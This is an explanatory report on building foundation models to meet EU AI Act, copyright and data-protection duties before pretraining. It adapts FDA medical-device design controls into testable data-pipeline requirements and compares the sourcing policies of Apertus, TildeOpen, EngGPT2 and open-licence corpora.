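# Building foundation models to satisfy regulation from the start

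## The legal duties and why they bear on pretraining

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, such as translation and drafting medical notes. Building one to satisfy regulation from the start, sometimes called compliance by design, means working out the legal requirements on copyright, personal data and transparency before training begins, then choosing data and training methods to meet them. Developers have more commonly trained first and dealt with legal objections as they arose. Some publicly funded groups in Europe have tried compliance by design, and their main example is the Swiss language model Apertus, released in September 2025.

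The law affects pretraining most, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), gives the example of a trained model that rates "catches the worm" as the most likely ending after "The early bird". The model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers now use trillions of tokens to train it to do this well. Hardly anyone can license that much text, so most of it comes from web crawls, which are collections of billions of pages fetched and stored by automated programs. These collections contain news articles and forum posts, but also copied books and private people's names and addresses.

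Developers differ in what they release after training. An open-weight model comes with its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so outsiders can run it on their own machines. A fully open model also comes with its code and its training data, or at least the means to rebuild that data. A sovereign model is one that a country or region builds to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and it may be open or closed.

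Apertus is a sovereign and fully open model created by more than 100 scientists from ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss universities. According to an SATW article, training took several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the electricity bill was above a million Swiss francs. The article also describes Apertus as the only large language model fully compatible with the EU's AI Act and local data protection laws. The article's named expert works at ETH Zurich, which helped build the model, so this claim comes from the builders' side and has to be checked against what the law requires.

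### The duties in EU law

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates foundation models under the name "general-purpose AI models". The legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, covers models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition is open to interpretation, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion weights. The duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever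 the provider is based, and offering a model as a free download counts as placing it on the market.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, lists four duties. A provider must:

- (a) draw up technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing process, and give it to the authorities on request;
- (b) inform the companies that build products on the model, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own obligations;
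- (c) put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies";
- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.

Points (c) and (d) affect pretraining most. A copyright policy has no effect unless some step in data preparation looks for reservations and removes the texts they cover, and a provider cannot summarise sources it never recorded. The Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. Apertus, one of the first models under the new rules, took several months to train, so its team must have assembled most of the data before it could see the template.

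Providers of open-source models are exempt from points (a) and (b) if their licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission adds the condition that the provider must not monetise the model. Points (c) and (d) still apply to everyone, because open weights and documentation serve much of the purpose of points (a) and (b), but weights do not show which texts the model was trained on. The provider of an open sovereign model therefore still has the two duties that depend on what happened before and during pretraining. The exemption does not apply to models "with systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to begin at 10^25 operations of training compute.

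Point (c) refers to the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. Assembling a corpus requires copying works, which needs either permission or an exception. Article 4 of the directive provides an exception for text and data mining, defined as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The exception covers "lawfully accessible works", and the miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It applies only if rightholders have not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content (as quoted by the W3C, the web's main standards body). Rightholders most often make this reservation, known as an opt-out, through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers may fetch. Once a rightholder has opted out, a developer needs authorisation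 to mine the work (European Parliament, 2026).

The EU's Court of Justice is now considering whether training a language model involves reproduction and whether the Article 4 exception covers it. A Hungarian court referred these questions in *Like Company v Google*, a case about a chatbot's use of a publisher's news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November 2026 to advise the judges before they rule, concludes that training does involve acts of reproduction. Applying the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions, it finds that Article 4 does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably prejudice rightholders. This suggests that the exception is wide enough to cover training.

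Szpunar also considers both training questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on this publisher's articles. The judges could agree and leave the questions unanswered. European developers in late 2026 are therefore relying on a reading of Article 4 that underlies most of the regulatory system but that the Court has not yet confirmed.

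The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a legal basis for processing personal data, which web crawls contain in bulk. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own purpose against the rights of the people in the data. Those people may also ask for access to their data, or for its correction or erasure. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised against presuming that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It also said that authorities could order the erasure of a model trained unlawfully.

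### Dates, penalties and the Code of Practice

The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Article 113 of the Act, in the version given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applied the chapter on general-purpose models from the 2025 date but delayed Article 101, on fines. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Apertus was released a month after the duties began, so it had no such transition period.

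Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines for intentional or negligent breaches can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a university consortium could be fined at most €15 million, which is large compared with the electricity bill for Apertus. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It has begun with requests for information, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers that the Office expected providers to have their documentation ready by then.

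Providers can show compliance by following *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral are among the signatories; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus do not appear on the Commission's list, which may lag behind new signatures. A provider outside the Code has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

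A signatory could follow every measure in the copyright chapter and still lose a copyright case before a national court. According to the chapter's preamble, as quoted by the advocacy network Culture Action Europe, adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law".

### California and Switzerland

Other jurisdictions require less, or different things. California's law on training data transparency, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must state, among other things, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed them. This requirement resembles point (d) of the AI Act, but the California law has no counterpart to point (c), and a developer can comply with the California law by disclosing a practice that would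 be unlawful in Europe.

Switzerland has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its revised data protection act, in force since September 2023, applies to personal data in a corpus much as the GDPR does, and its copyright act permits copying for scientific research without giving rightholders an opt-out. Under Swiss copyright law alone, a university team with lawful access to web pages would have a fair argument for ignoring robots.txt when it trains a research model. But a recital of the AI Act, an introductory passage that guides the act's interpretation, extends the copyright duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place.

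### Why a late correction is expensive

All these duties would matter less to pretraining if a developer could fix the data afterwards. A database allows that, since one can delete a row and leave the others untouched. A trained model has no rows. Training changes the weights in a long series of small steps, each of the form

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t), B(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, B(t) for the batch of text that the model sees at that step, L for its prediction error on the batch, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. Suppose that an opted-out article was in batch 1,000. Subtracting its contribution from the finished weights does not undo it, because step 1,001 started from weights that the article had already moved, and so did every step after that. The exact remedy is to go back to a copy of the weights from before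 batch 1,000, if one exists, and repeat the rest of the training without the article. Researchers in "machine unlearning" look for cheaper approximations, but it is hard to prove that a text has gone rather than become difficult to elicit.

A developer who finds a problem late can therefore retrain the model for about what it originally cost, filter its outputs, or pay the people with a claim. Filtering leaves the weights unchanged, and it does nothing for an open model, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

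The best-known payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit that book authors brought in California. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate libraries. According to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (Yamada, 2026), the court held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, the flexible American exception to copyright, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require the company to alter or withdraw a model.

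The case is an imperfect illustration, because the liability arose from how the company acquired the books and would have existed even if it had never trained on them. But it does show that prevention was cheapest at the point of collection, where a rule against using pirate libraries would have cost next to nothing. The same rule would help in the EU, where Article 4 covers only works to which the miner has lawful access. American developers also cannot count on the part of the ruling that favoured the company. Yamada notes that a Delaware court rejected the fair use defence of a company that had trained a legal research tool on a publisher's case summaries, and that the appeals court affirmed.

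### Three kinds of duty

How much of this a developer can build in beforehand depends on the kind of duty. Some duties are *executable*, meaning that once the rule is written down, a data pipeline (the programs that turn raw crawls into a training corpus) can apply it to every document. For example, a pipeline can remove all pages from a given list of websites, or count the pages from each domain for the public summary. Executable duties differ from others in that two engineers who apply the rule to the same data get the same result and can use a log to prove they applied it.

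Other duties require *judgement*. Article 4 accepts a reservation made "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", and the words "such as" leave open whether a sentence in a website's terms of use is enough. The Commission found this unclear enough to open a consultation on 1 December 2025 on which opt-out protocols providers must respect (CADE, *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*). After the consultation closed, the law firm CMS wrote that stakeholders still had to negotiate an agreed list. The phrase "sufficiently detailed" and the balancing of legitimate interests under the GDPR also require judgement. A developer cannot wait for every answer, so it picks an interpretation and turns it into an executable rule. If that interpretation is wrong, the pipeline may run without error and still produce an unlawful result.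 The record of who chose a rule, and why, therefore matters as much as the log of its execution.

The remaining duties are *use-dependent*, and nobody can meet them during pretraining because they depend on facts that do not exist yet. For example, whether a model is safe enough to summarise patient records depends on the hospital, the staff who read the summaries and the product around the model. The pretraining team can pass on what it knows about the model's limits, which is the purpose of point (b), but the product's maker has to show that it is safe.

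Copyright compliance also depends partly on how a model is used. The part of the *Like Company* case that Szpunar considers admissible concerns retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches news articles when a user asks a question and composes its answer from them. Szpunar treats this as an online use of press publications that may or may not be lawful, depending on the circumstances. Even if a model's builders removed every opted-out page from its training corpus, a chatbot built on the model could still fetch those pages.

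## Writing the law as testable requirements: the medical device method

A pretraining team that knows its legal duties still has to turn each one into something a program can do and a colleague can check. Medical device makers have had to work this way for almost thirty years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires them to follow design controls, which means writing down what a device must do, designing it to meet those requirements, testing the result and keeping a record of all of it. The requirements include legal ones. In *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), the notice that introduced the rule, the FDA listed "applicable standards and regulatory requirements" among the things a manufacturer must define before designing, along with performance, safety and labelling.

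### Design controls step by step

The original rule was section 820.30 of Title 21 of the US regulations. Its text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014), has ten short paragraphs. The rule covered all medium- and high-risk devices (classes II and III) and a few low-risk ones, including any automated with software. To illustrate the steps, suppose a company is designing a bedside pump that delivers a drug into a vein and must warn the nurse when the tube is blocked.

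The company begins with a plan that describes the design work, assigns responsibility for it, and identifies the other groups that contribute, such as purchasing or regulatory affairs. During the FDA's consultation on the rule, one commenter objected that a plan ignores how creative and changeable design is. The FDA replied that it expected plans to change, and the rule requires manufacturers to review, update and approve them as the design evolves.

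The design inputs, which are the requirements, come next. "Nurses must notice a blockage" is a need that can't be tested as it stands. The corresponding input might be that the pump must sound an alarm of at least 70 decibels, measured one metre away, within five seconds of a blockage. A designated person approves each input with a signature and a date. The manufacturer must also have a procedure for handling incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements.

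Design outputs are the drawings, code, loudspeaker specification, instructions for use and other material that designers produce in response to the inputs. They must include or refer to acceptance criteria so that someone can check them against the inputs. The company also holds formal design reviews at planned stages, and at least one participant must have no direct responsibility for the stage under review. A small manufacturer argued in the consultation that these reviews solve communication problems that small firms do not have. The agency kept the requirement but allowed small firms to fit the reviews to their size.

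Verification confirms that the outputs meet the inputs, as when an engineer blocks the tube and measures the alarm. Validation confirms that the device meets its users' needs and suits its intended use. The company has to validate units from the first production runs, or their equivalent, under real or simulated conditions. It might ask nurses to work a night shift on a mock ward with several pumps running. A pump whose alarm sounds at 72 decibels after four seconds passes verification, but it fails validation if the nurses mistake the alarm for the monitor at the next bed. If so, the input was wrong, and the company has to rewrite it.

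The remaining steps protect a design that has passed. In design transfer, the company makes sure its production specifications reproduce the design correctly. Under change control, it documents, tests and approves every later change before making it. All the records go into a design history file, which must show that the company developed the device according to its plan and the rule.

Engineers often draw these steps for software as a letter V. In *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024) describe the left arm as going down from user needs to system requirements and then to increasingly detailed software requirements. Each level has its own test on the right arm, from tests of single units of code up to acceptance tests with users. Traceability, the ability to go from any output back to the input it serves, connects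 these parts. It lets a reviewer find requirements that have no test and code that serves no requirement.

### The 2026 replacement

The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, now marks section 820.30 as "reserved", meaning it has no text (*Quality Management System Regulation*, 2024). On 2 February 2026 a new regulation took effect that incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management at device makers. The same classes of manufacturer must now follow clause 7.3 of that standard, on design and development, which covers the same steps.

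The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) says the change is meant to align American requirements with those of other regulators. The agency's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) estimated a net saving of about $532 million a year. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, but the design history file has become the design and development file, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Issues Technical Amendments to Align Device Regulations With the New QMSR*. An FDA spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2 year transition* said that the old regulation explicitly addressed risk management under design validation, whereas the new one addresses it throughout.

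A developer outside medicine can use either version. ISO sells its standard, so the retired American text is still the easiest free description of the method.

### What the recall evidence supports

The FDA's first manufacturing rules, from 1978, governed how companies made, packed, stored and installed devices. A factory could follow them perfectly and still turn out a badly designed product. In January 1990 the agency published an analysis of recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, which found that about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls were errors designed into the device. The products ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers and ventilators. A later study of software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991 traced over 90% of software failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production. Congress gave the agency authority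 over design in November 1990. The FDA issued a rule that included design controls in October 1996, and it took effect in June 1997. For the first year, inspectors noted breaches of the design controls but took no action on them.

Changes to finished software also caused problems. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) covers 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software failures caused 242 (7.7%) of them, and in 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer introduced the defect when it changed the software after its first production and distribution.

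These numbers are good evidence of where faults entered, but much weaker evidence that design controls keep faults out. The 44% is a share of recalls, so it doesn't cover the many devices that were never recalled, and the agency claimed only that adequate controls "may have" prevented the errors. The software figures for 1992 to 1998 mostly describe the years before the rule took effect.

Comparing the number of recalls before and after 1997 would not settle the matter either, because recalls rise and fall for other reasons. *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 1,635 recalls from 1983 to 1988, with at most 200 a year before 1985 and around 300 or more a year after 1985. The auditors mentioned a new duty to report device problems, more complex devices and closer surveillance as possible explanations, but their descriptive study could not attribute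 the rise to any of these. A fall after 1997 would be just as hard to explain, because the rule applied to every manufacturer of the covered devices at once and left no comparable group without it.

Design faults persisted. The FDA (2014) named design, software and non-conforming materials as the most frequent causes of recalls, and thought solving these problems might prevent up to 400 recalls a year. Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog, found that device design and software design explained many recalls in every clinical specialty. This does not prove the rule failed, since nobody knows how many recalls there would have been without it.

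For pretraining, the findings on where faults enter matter more than the disputed benefit of the rule. The FDA pointed out that because software is easy to copy, its quality depends mainly on its design and development. The same holds for a foundation model, since every downloaded copy has the fault if the team chose the wrong data. The 79% figure also suggests that data filters need testing again after a small correction, even if they passed their earlier tests.

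### From legal duty to test

The table below applies the method to an imaginary pretraining run. Each row begins with a legal duty and ends with a test that the pipeline can fail.

| Duty | Requirement (design input) | Pipeline output | Test (verification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect opt-outs (AI Act, Article 53) | The corpus contains no page that its website's robots.txt closed to any crawler on an agreed list, as of a fixed date | Filtered corpus; saved robots.txt files; log of removals | A separately written program rechecks 10,000 random kept documents against the saved files. Pass if it finds no violation |
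| Copy only lawfully accessible works (copyright directive, Article 4) | Every dataset comes from an approved list of sources, which excludes pirate libraries | Signed source list; a source label on each document | Search the corpus for passages from 1,000 books known to circulate in pirate libraries. Pass if every match traces back to a lawful source |
| Limit personal data (GDPR) | The text contains no private email addresses, phone numbers or bank account numbers | Text with placeholders; a count of replacements by type | Two people read 3,000 random documents. Pass if they find none |
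| Summarise the training content (AI Act, Article 53) | Every document has a record of its source, collection date and licence | Provenance records; totals by source | Recompute the totals from the corpus itself. Pass if they match the draft summary and no record is blank |

The second column contains the legal judgement, and the columns after it are engineering. For example, the GDPR does not order developers to delete phone numbers. The team has decided that removing them helps its own interests outweigh those of the people in the data. A lawyer should approve that decision, as a designated person approves a design input.

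The number 10,000 in the first row needs some arithmetic. Suppose that a share p of the kept documents violates the requirement. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean sample is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the solution is close to p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 10,000, p is about 0.0003, so if the sample is clean, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of the kept documents violate the requirement. The 3,000 documents in the third row give a limit of 0.1%. This limit holds only if the readers notice every phone number. If they notice only 80%, it rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%.

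A limit of 0.03% allows up to 300,000 violations in a corpus of a billion documents. If a program does the checking, the team may as well recheck every document. Sampling makes sense when each check takes a lot of work, such as when a person has to read the page or look up the site's terms.

Random samples are also poor at finding a failure that affects only one rightholder. If a publisher has 10,000 articles in a billion-document corpus, a random sample of 10,000 documents has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The test would therefore pass about nine times out of ten even if the filter had missed the publisher's opt-out completely. Checking one kept page from every website would catch the error.

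When a recheck finds a violation, the team has to find and repair the fault in the filter, rerun the step and draw a new sample, as well as delete the offending document.

Design transfer also has a counterpart in pretraining. A team usually develops its filters on a small part of the data and then runs them over the whole corpus on thousands of processors, where some jobs crash and restart. The tests should therefore use the output of the full run, just as a device maker validates units from real production. Granlund and colleagues describe a practice called RegOps, in which developers write compliance checks as code and build them into the development pipeline. It is meant to ease the conflict between programmers, who see regulatory staff as slowing them down, and regulatory staff, who see programmers as undisciplined. A pretraining pipeline could use such checks to stop automatically when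 a test fails.

The method works badly when applied after the fact. When the FDA consulted on its rule, one commenter asked how it would apply to devices still in clinical studies, which had been exempt from the manufacturing rules. The FDA decided that design controls should apply during the studies, because manufacturers that waited until the end would be too late to benefit. University groups are similarly tempted to wait when a model starts as an experiment and is only later released. By then, websites may have changed their robots.txt files, and a team that didn't save them at the time can't reconstruct the evidence for the first row of the table.

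### What device regulators advise for AI

Device regulators have begun to adapt the method to machine learning. On 7 April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national authorities align their approaches, issued a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The draft has no legal force and is not intended as regulation or guidance. It divides the life of an AI-enabled device into eight steps, from planning to retirement. The first two, planning and data collection, are the most relevant to pretraining.

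During planning, the manufacturer defines the intended use and considers whether AI is the right tool, since a simple set of rules may do the job with less risk. It also chooses preliminary performance measures, pass marks and statistical methods, because these can affect how it collects and uses data. Pretraining teams could adopt this practice unchanged, since passing means little if a team sets the pass mark after seeing the result.

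The IMDRF recommends that manufacturers define what data to include and exclude before collecting any, and write the cleaning procedures in advance, with thresholds for when to stop. They should validate that the processing pipeline gives reproducible results, and consider labelling synthetic data as such when they generate it. The draft also distinguishes data lineage from data provenance. Lineage records the data's origin and each later transformation and move, so that a manufacturer can trace a device fault to its cause. Provenance records the inputs, organisations, systems and processes that created the data. The opt-out row of the table needs both, since the team has to know where a page came from and which version of the filter let it through.

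The draft is harder to apply to a general model where it calls for data that are "fit-for-purpose" and representative. For a device that reads chest X-rays, this means data that resemble the patients and scanners it will be used with. A web corpus for a general model has no such target population. The IMDRF likewise warns device makers that general-purpose models have typically not been trained on data that represent their devices' patients.

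A manufacturer that builds on a foundation model should follow good practice for "software of unknown provenance", meaning software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device or whose development records are inadequate. It should assess the supplier's credibility, the model's provenance and version history, and how gaps in the information affect safety. A model with a complete design file would still fall under this term if it wasn't developed for a medical device, but the manufacturer would at least have records to assess.

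### Where the analogy breaks

A device maker validates a product against a stated intended use. If a pump is for hospital wards, the company tests it with nurses on a ward. Most of validation does not carry over to pretraining, because a foundation model may translate letters, write code or summarise patient records, and its developer cannot list every user whose needs it should meet. Verification carries over almost unchanged, because it needs only a written requirement and an output to compare with it.

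A developer could narrow the gap by declaring an intended use. The team behind a sovereign model might state that the model is meant to serve speakers of the national languages, and then test it with them. This would validate the model, but only for that use, and an open licence lets people use it for many other purposes. Aboy and Minssen, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describe device testing as a sequence of bench tests, performance standards and clinical studies before sale, followed by data from real-world use. The pretraining team can do the equivalent of bench tests, but clinical studies have to wait until someone builds a clinical product.

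The lack of an intended use matters less for the duties on training data than for those on safety. Copying an opted-out article is the same problem whether the model later writes poems or discharge letters. The harder question for the training data duties is whether the team's requirement matches the law. If the courts accept opt-outs stated in a website's terms of use, the requirement in the first row of the table is too narrow. Rechecking 10,000 documents would not reveal that, because the recheck relies on the same reading of the law.

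Device makers face unclear requirements. In the consultation before the 1996 rule, several commenters wanted it to adopt a phrase from an international standard, under which the manufacturer resolves ambiguities "with those responsible for imposing these requirements". The FDA agreed and required manufacturers to have a mechanism for handling ambiguous requirements. A device maker can follow the standard's advice by asking the agency. An AI developer can put questions to the European Commission, but the Court of Justice has the final say on EU copyright law, and it answers questions from national courts, not from developers.

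A team can write design inputs while the law is unsettled, because any filter it builds already contains a reading of the law. The design file is the place to record that reading, and a useful entry would also give the reason for it, the person who approved it and the events that would reopen it, such as a judgment in *Like Company* or a list of accepted opt-out protocols from the Commission. When one of these events occurs, the team can use traceability to find every output that depends on the old reading.

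The record does not make a late correction any cheaper, which is a reason to choose the stricter reading of the law in doubtful cases. Leaving doubtful texts out is the better choice if the cost of retraining or settling later, multiplied by the probability that the strict reading prevails, is greater than the value the texts add to the model. If a correction would cost 10 million francs and the team puts the probability at one in five, keeping the texts is justified only if they are worth more than 2 million francs. Nobody knows the probability with any precision, but making even a rough estimate forces the lawyers and the engineers to discuss the same decision.

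A formal process can also make a bad interpretation look sound. A team may collect every required signature for an input that no judge would accept. The FDA anticipated this and stated that a manufacturer whose inputs fail to address the intended use has broken the rule, however good its procedures are.

Granlund and colleagues note that design controls also assume that a device's risk profile is fairly static and that the manufacturer validates each change before deployment. AI systems that keep learning after deployment do not fit these assumptions. A foundation model with fixed weights fits them better, at least until someone trains it further.

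### The wider case for copying the FDA

Some have argued for borrowing much more than design controls. The fullest case is *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It compared foundation models with class III devices, the FDA's highest risk category, and found the models at least as complex and more novel, with risks that might be just as severe. It recommended that regulators require advance notice of large training runs, documentation of datasets, and approval before a model goes on the market.

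Much of the argument is that if a regulator can block a product, the developer has a strong reason to supply evidence of its safety, and the burden of proof no longer falls on the people the product might harm. The institute also distinguished the point where a risk arises from the point where it spreads beyond control. A fault may arise in the training data and spread when the developer releases the model, so the time to check is between the two. The FDA gained its powers only after disasters. The 1938 law that introduced review before marketing followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a medicine containing a toxic, untested solvent. The institute wanted governments to act sooner with AI.

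The Ada Lovelace Institute's paper also contains some of the best objections to this approach. If approval required anything like a multi-stage clinical trial, which can cost tens of millions of dollars, only large companies could afford to build foundation models, and university consortia would be among the first to give up. The FDA also judges products in narrow medical contexts, so its methods may miss risks that come from general use. The agency sometimes depends on industry for expertise, and around a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. An approval decision also needs a standard of safety, and nobody had agreed on one for foundation models. The Institute proposed starting with light approval requirements and strict transparency, so that regulators could learn what to ask for. An opponent could fairly reply that regulators would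 then be licensing products before anyone knows what a licence should certify.

The EU does not require foundation models to be approved before release. The AI Act requires documentation and lets the Commission investigate and demand corrections after release. Design controls do not depend on an approval step, so a developer can adopt them under the AI Act without waiting for a new law.

But the developer would then lose the outside pressure that supports the method in medicine. Under US law, a device maker that ignores the regulation has an "adulterated" product and faces regulatory action. A pretraining team that voluntarily follows design controls assesses its own work, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that self-assessments have consistently been lower in quality than accredited outside audits. The FDA calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and advises manufacturers to use an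 independent evaluator where possible, or otherwise staff who took no part in the design. Several universities working together can arrange the second option cheaply, with a group at one writing the opt-out filter and a group at another writing the recheck. The second group can do its job only if the first has recorded where each document came from and what the website's rules were on the day it was collected.

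## Choosing training data and recording where it came from

The records a pretraining team can keep about its texts depend on how it chose its sources. It can copy the open web and remove texts whose rightholders have reserved their rights, or use datasets that others have compiled and rely on the compilers' checks. It can also restrict itself to text that is out of copyright or under an open licence, or negotiate with rightholders. European projects have tried all of these, sometimes combining two. The choice largely determines how much text a model gets, in which languages, and what its provider can prove later.

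### Apertus: the open web without opted-out sites

The Swiss universities built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and two lawyers from the firm Vischer advised them. The model has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). The project's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes training data of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English.

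The figure of 1,811 languages describes the data better than it describes the model. The team kept every language in its main multilingual dataset at its natural frequency, and the amount of web text drops quickly after the largest languages. The team had data in 149 languages for post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and tested the result in 94.

Most of the ordinary text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, through datasets that other groups had already filtered. The English datasets are FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ and DCLM-Edu. They overlap, and classifiers selected their text for educational or knowledge-rich content. FineWeb-2 supplies the other languages, with a higher-quality selection for 20 of the largest. StarCoderData contains code from public GitHub repositories, and FineMath and MegaMath contain mathematics. The team added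 Wikipedia, translated proceedings of the European Parliament and collections of worked instructions for the last 1.5 trillion tokens.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they limited themselves to "permissively-licensed data", but they did not require a licence for web pages. They required a permissive licence for code and filtered one large instruction collection for licences that allow commercial use. They treated a web page as usable unless its site's robots.txt blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, and they kept sites whose robots.txt they couldn't retrieve. This follows the logic of Article 4 of the copyright directive, under which a rightholder who says nothing has not reserved any rights.

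The team was stricter about post-training data. Every dataset had to have a documented collection procedure and a licence that permits redistribution and commercial use, according to the conference version of the paper (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026). The team excluded sources under share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. The pretraining mix does include Wikipedia, which is under a share-alike licence. One reason for the difference may be that the team wanted to republish its post-training datasets, whereas for pretraining it released scripts that rebuild the data.

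The strongest argument for this policy is that it covers more languages. Many small languages have no large store of digital text except the web, so a project that excluded web data would lose most of them. But the provider faces legal uncertainty over Article 4 and has to find the opt-outs itself.

### Relying on the compilers' checks

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, trained TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) name their main sources as four large web datasets (MADLAD-400, HPLT, CulturaX and FineWeb-2) and the openly licensed Common Pile. They did no crawling of their own, and they say they "depend on these upstream providers" to have checked for opt-outs. They added filters, including one that removed blacklisted websites.

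The copyright duty falls on the provider, so a compiler's oversight becomes the provider's breach, even though a small company can hardly repeat every compiler's work. Thousands of researchers use these datasets and report their faults, but the compilers' checks still have a known gap. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that web datasets typically respect robots.txt only as it stood on the day of the crawl, if they respect it at all. If Common Crawl copied an article in 2016 and the publisher opted out in 2023, the article usually stays in. Tilde admits that it depends on the compilers' checks, which at least lets a customer or regulator see which check is missing.

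Engineering Group, an Italian IT company, took a middle course with EngGPT2. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens, about a quarter of them Italian, from FineWeb-2, FineWeb-Edu and similar collections. They also relied on the original compilers for cleaning, but then ran a copyright filter of their own. It gives each record a risk score based on:

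- whether the address belongs to a listed newspaper, broadcaster, publisher or scientific journal;
- whether the text has the structure of a book or article, such as chapter headings or a table of contents;
- whether it contains a copyright notice, or a book or journal identifier.

Nearly 24% of records showed at least one of these signs. Raising the exclusion threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the share of the corpus removed from 18.8% to 5.9%. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report both results and treat the choice of threshold as a policy decision.

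The score estimates whether a text is a commercial publication, not whether its owner has opted out. Filtering by it removes the pages of a newspaper that never objected to text mining, but could easily keep posts by a blogger who blocked AI crawlers and printed no copyright notice. Rightholders can also object by email, and the company promises to leave their work out of future versions.

### Text with an open licence

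A project can avoid the problem of opt-outs by using only works whose copyright has expired or whose authors have already given permission, usually through a Creative Commons licence, a standard set of terms that authors attach to their work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of such text and the Comma models trained on it. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 2 trillion tokens before cleaning. The company PleIAs compiled a collection of similar size, which *Common Corpus* (2025) documents by licence and language.

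The policy has two advantages over training on web data. The compilers can publish the whole corpus for anyone to inspect, and the provider does not depend on Article 4 covering AI training. Some countries also exclude official texts from copyright, which adds to the supply of usable text. *PLLuM* (2025), the paper on a family of Polish models, cites the article of Polish law that excludes legislation, official documents and simple press releases from copyright protection.

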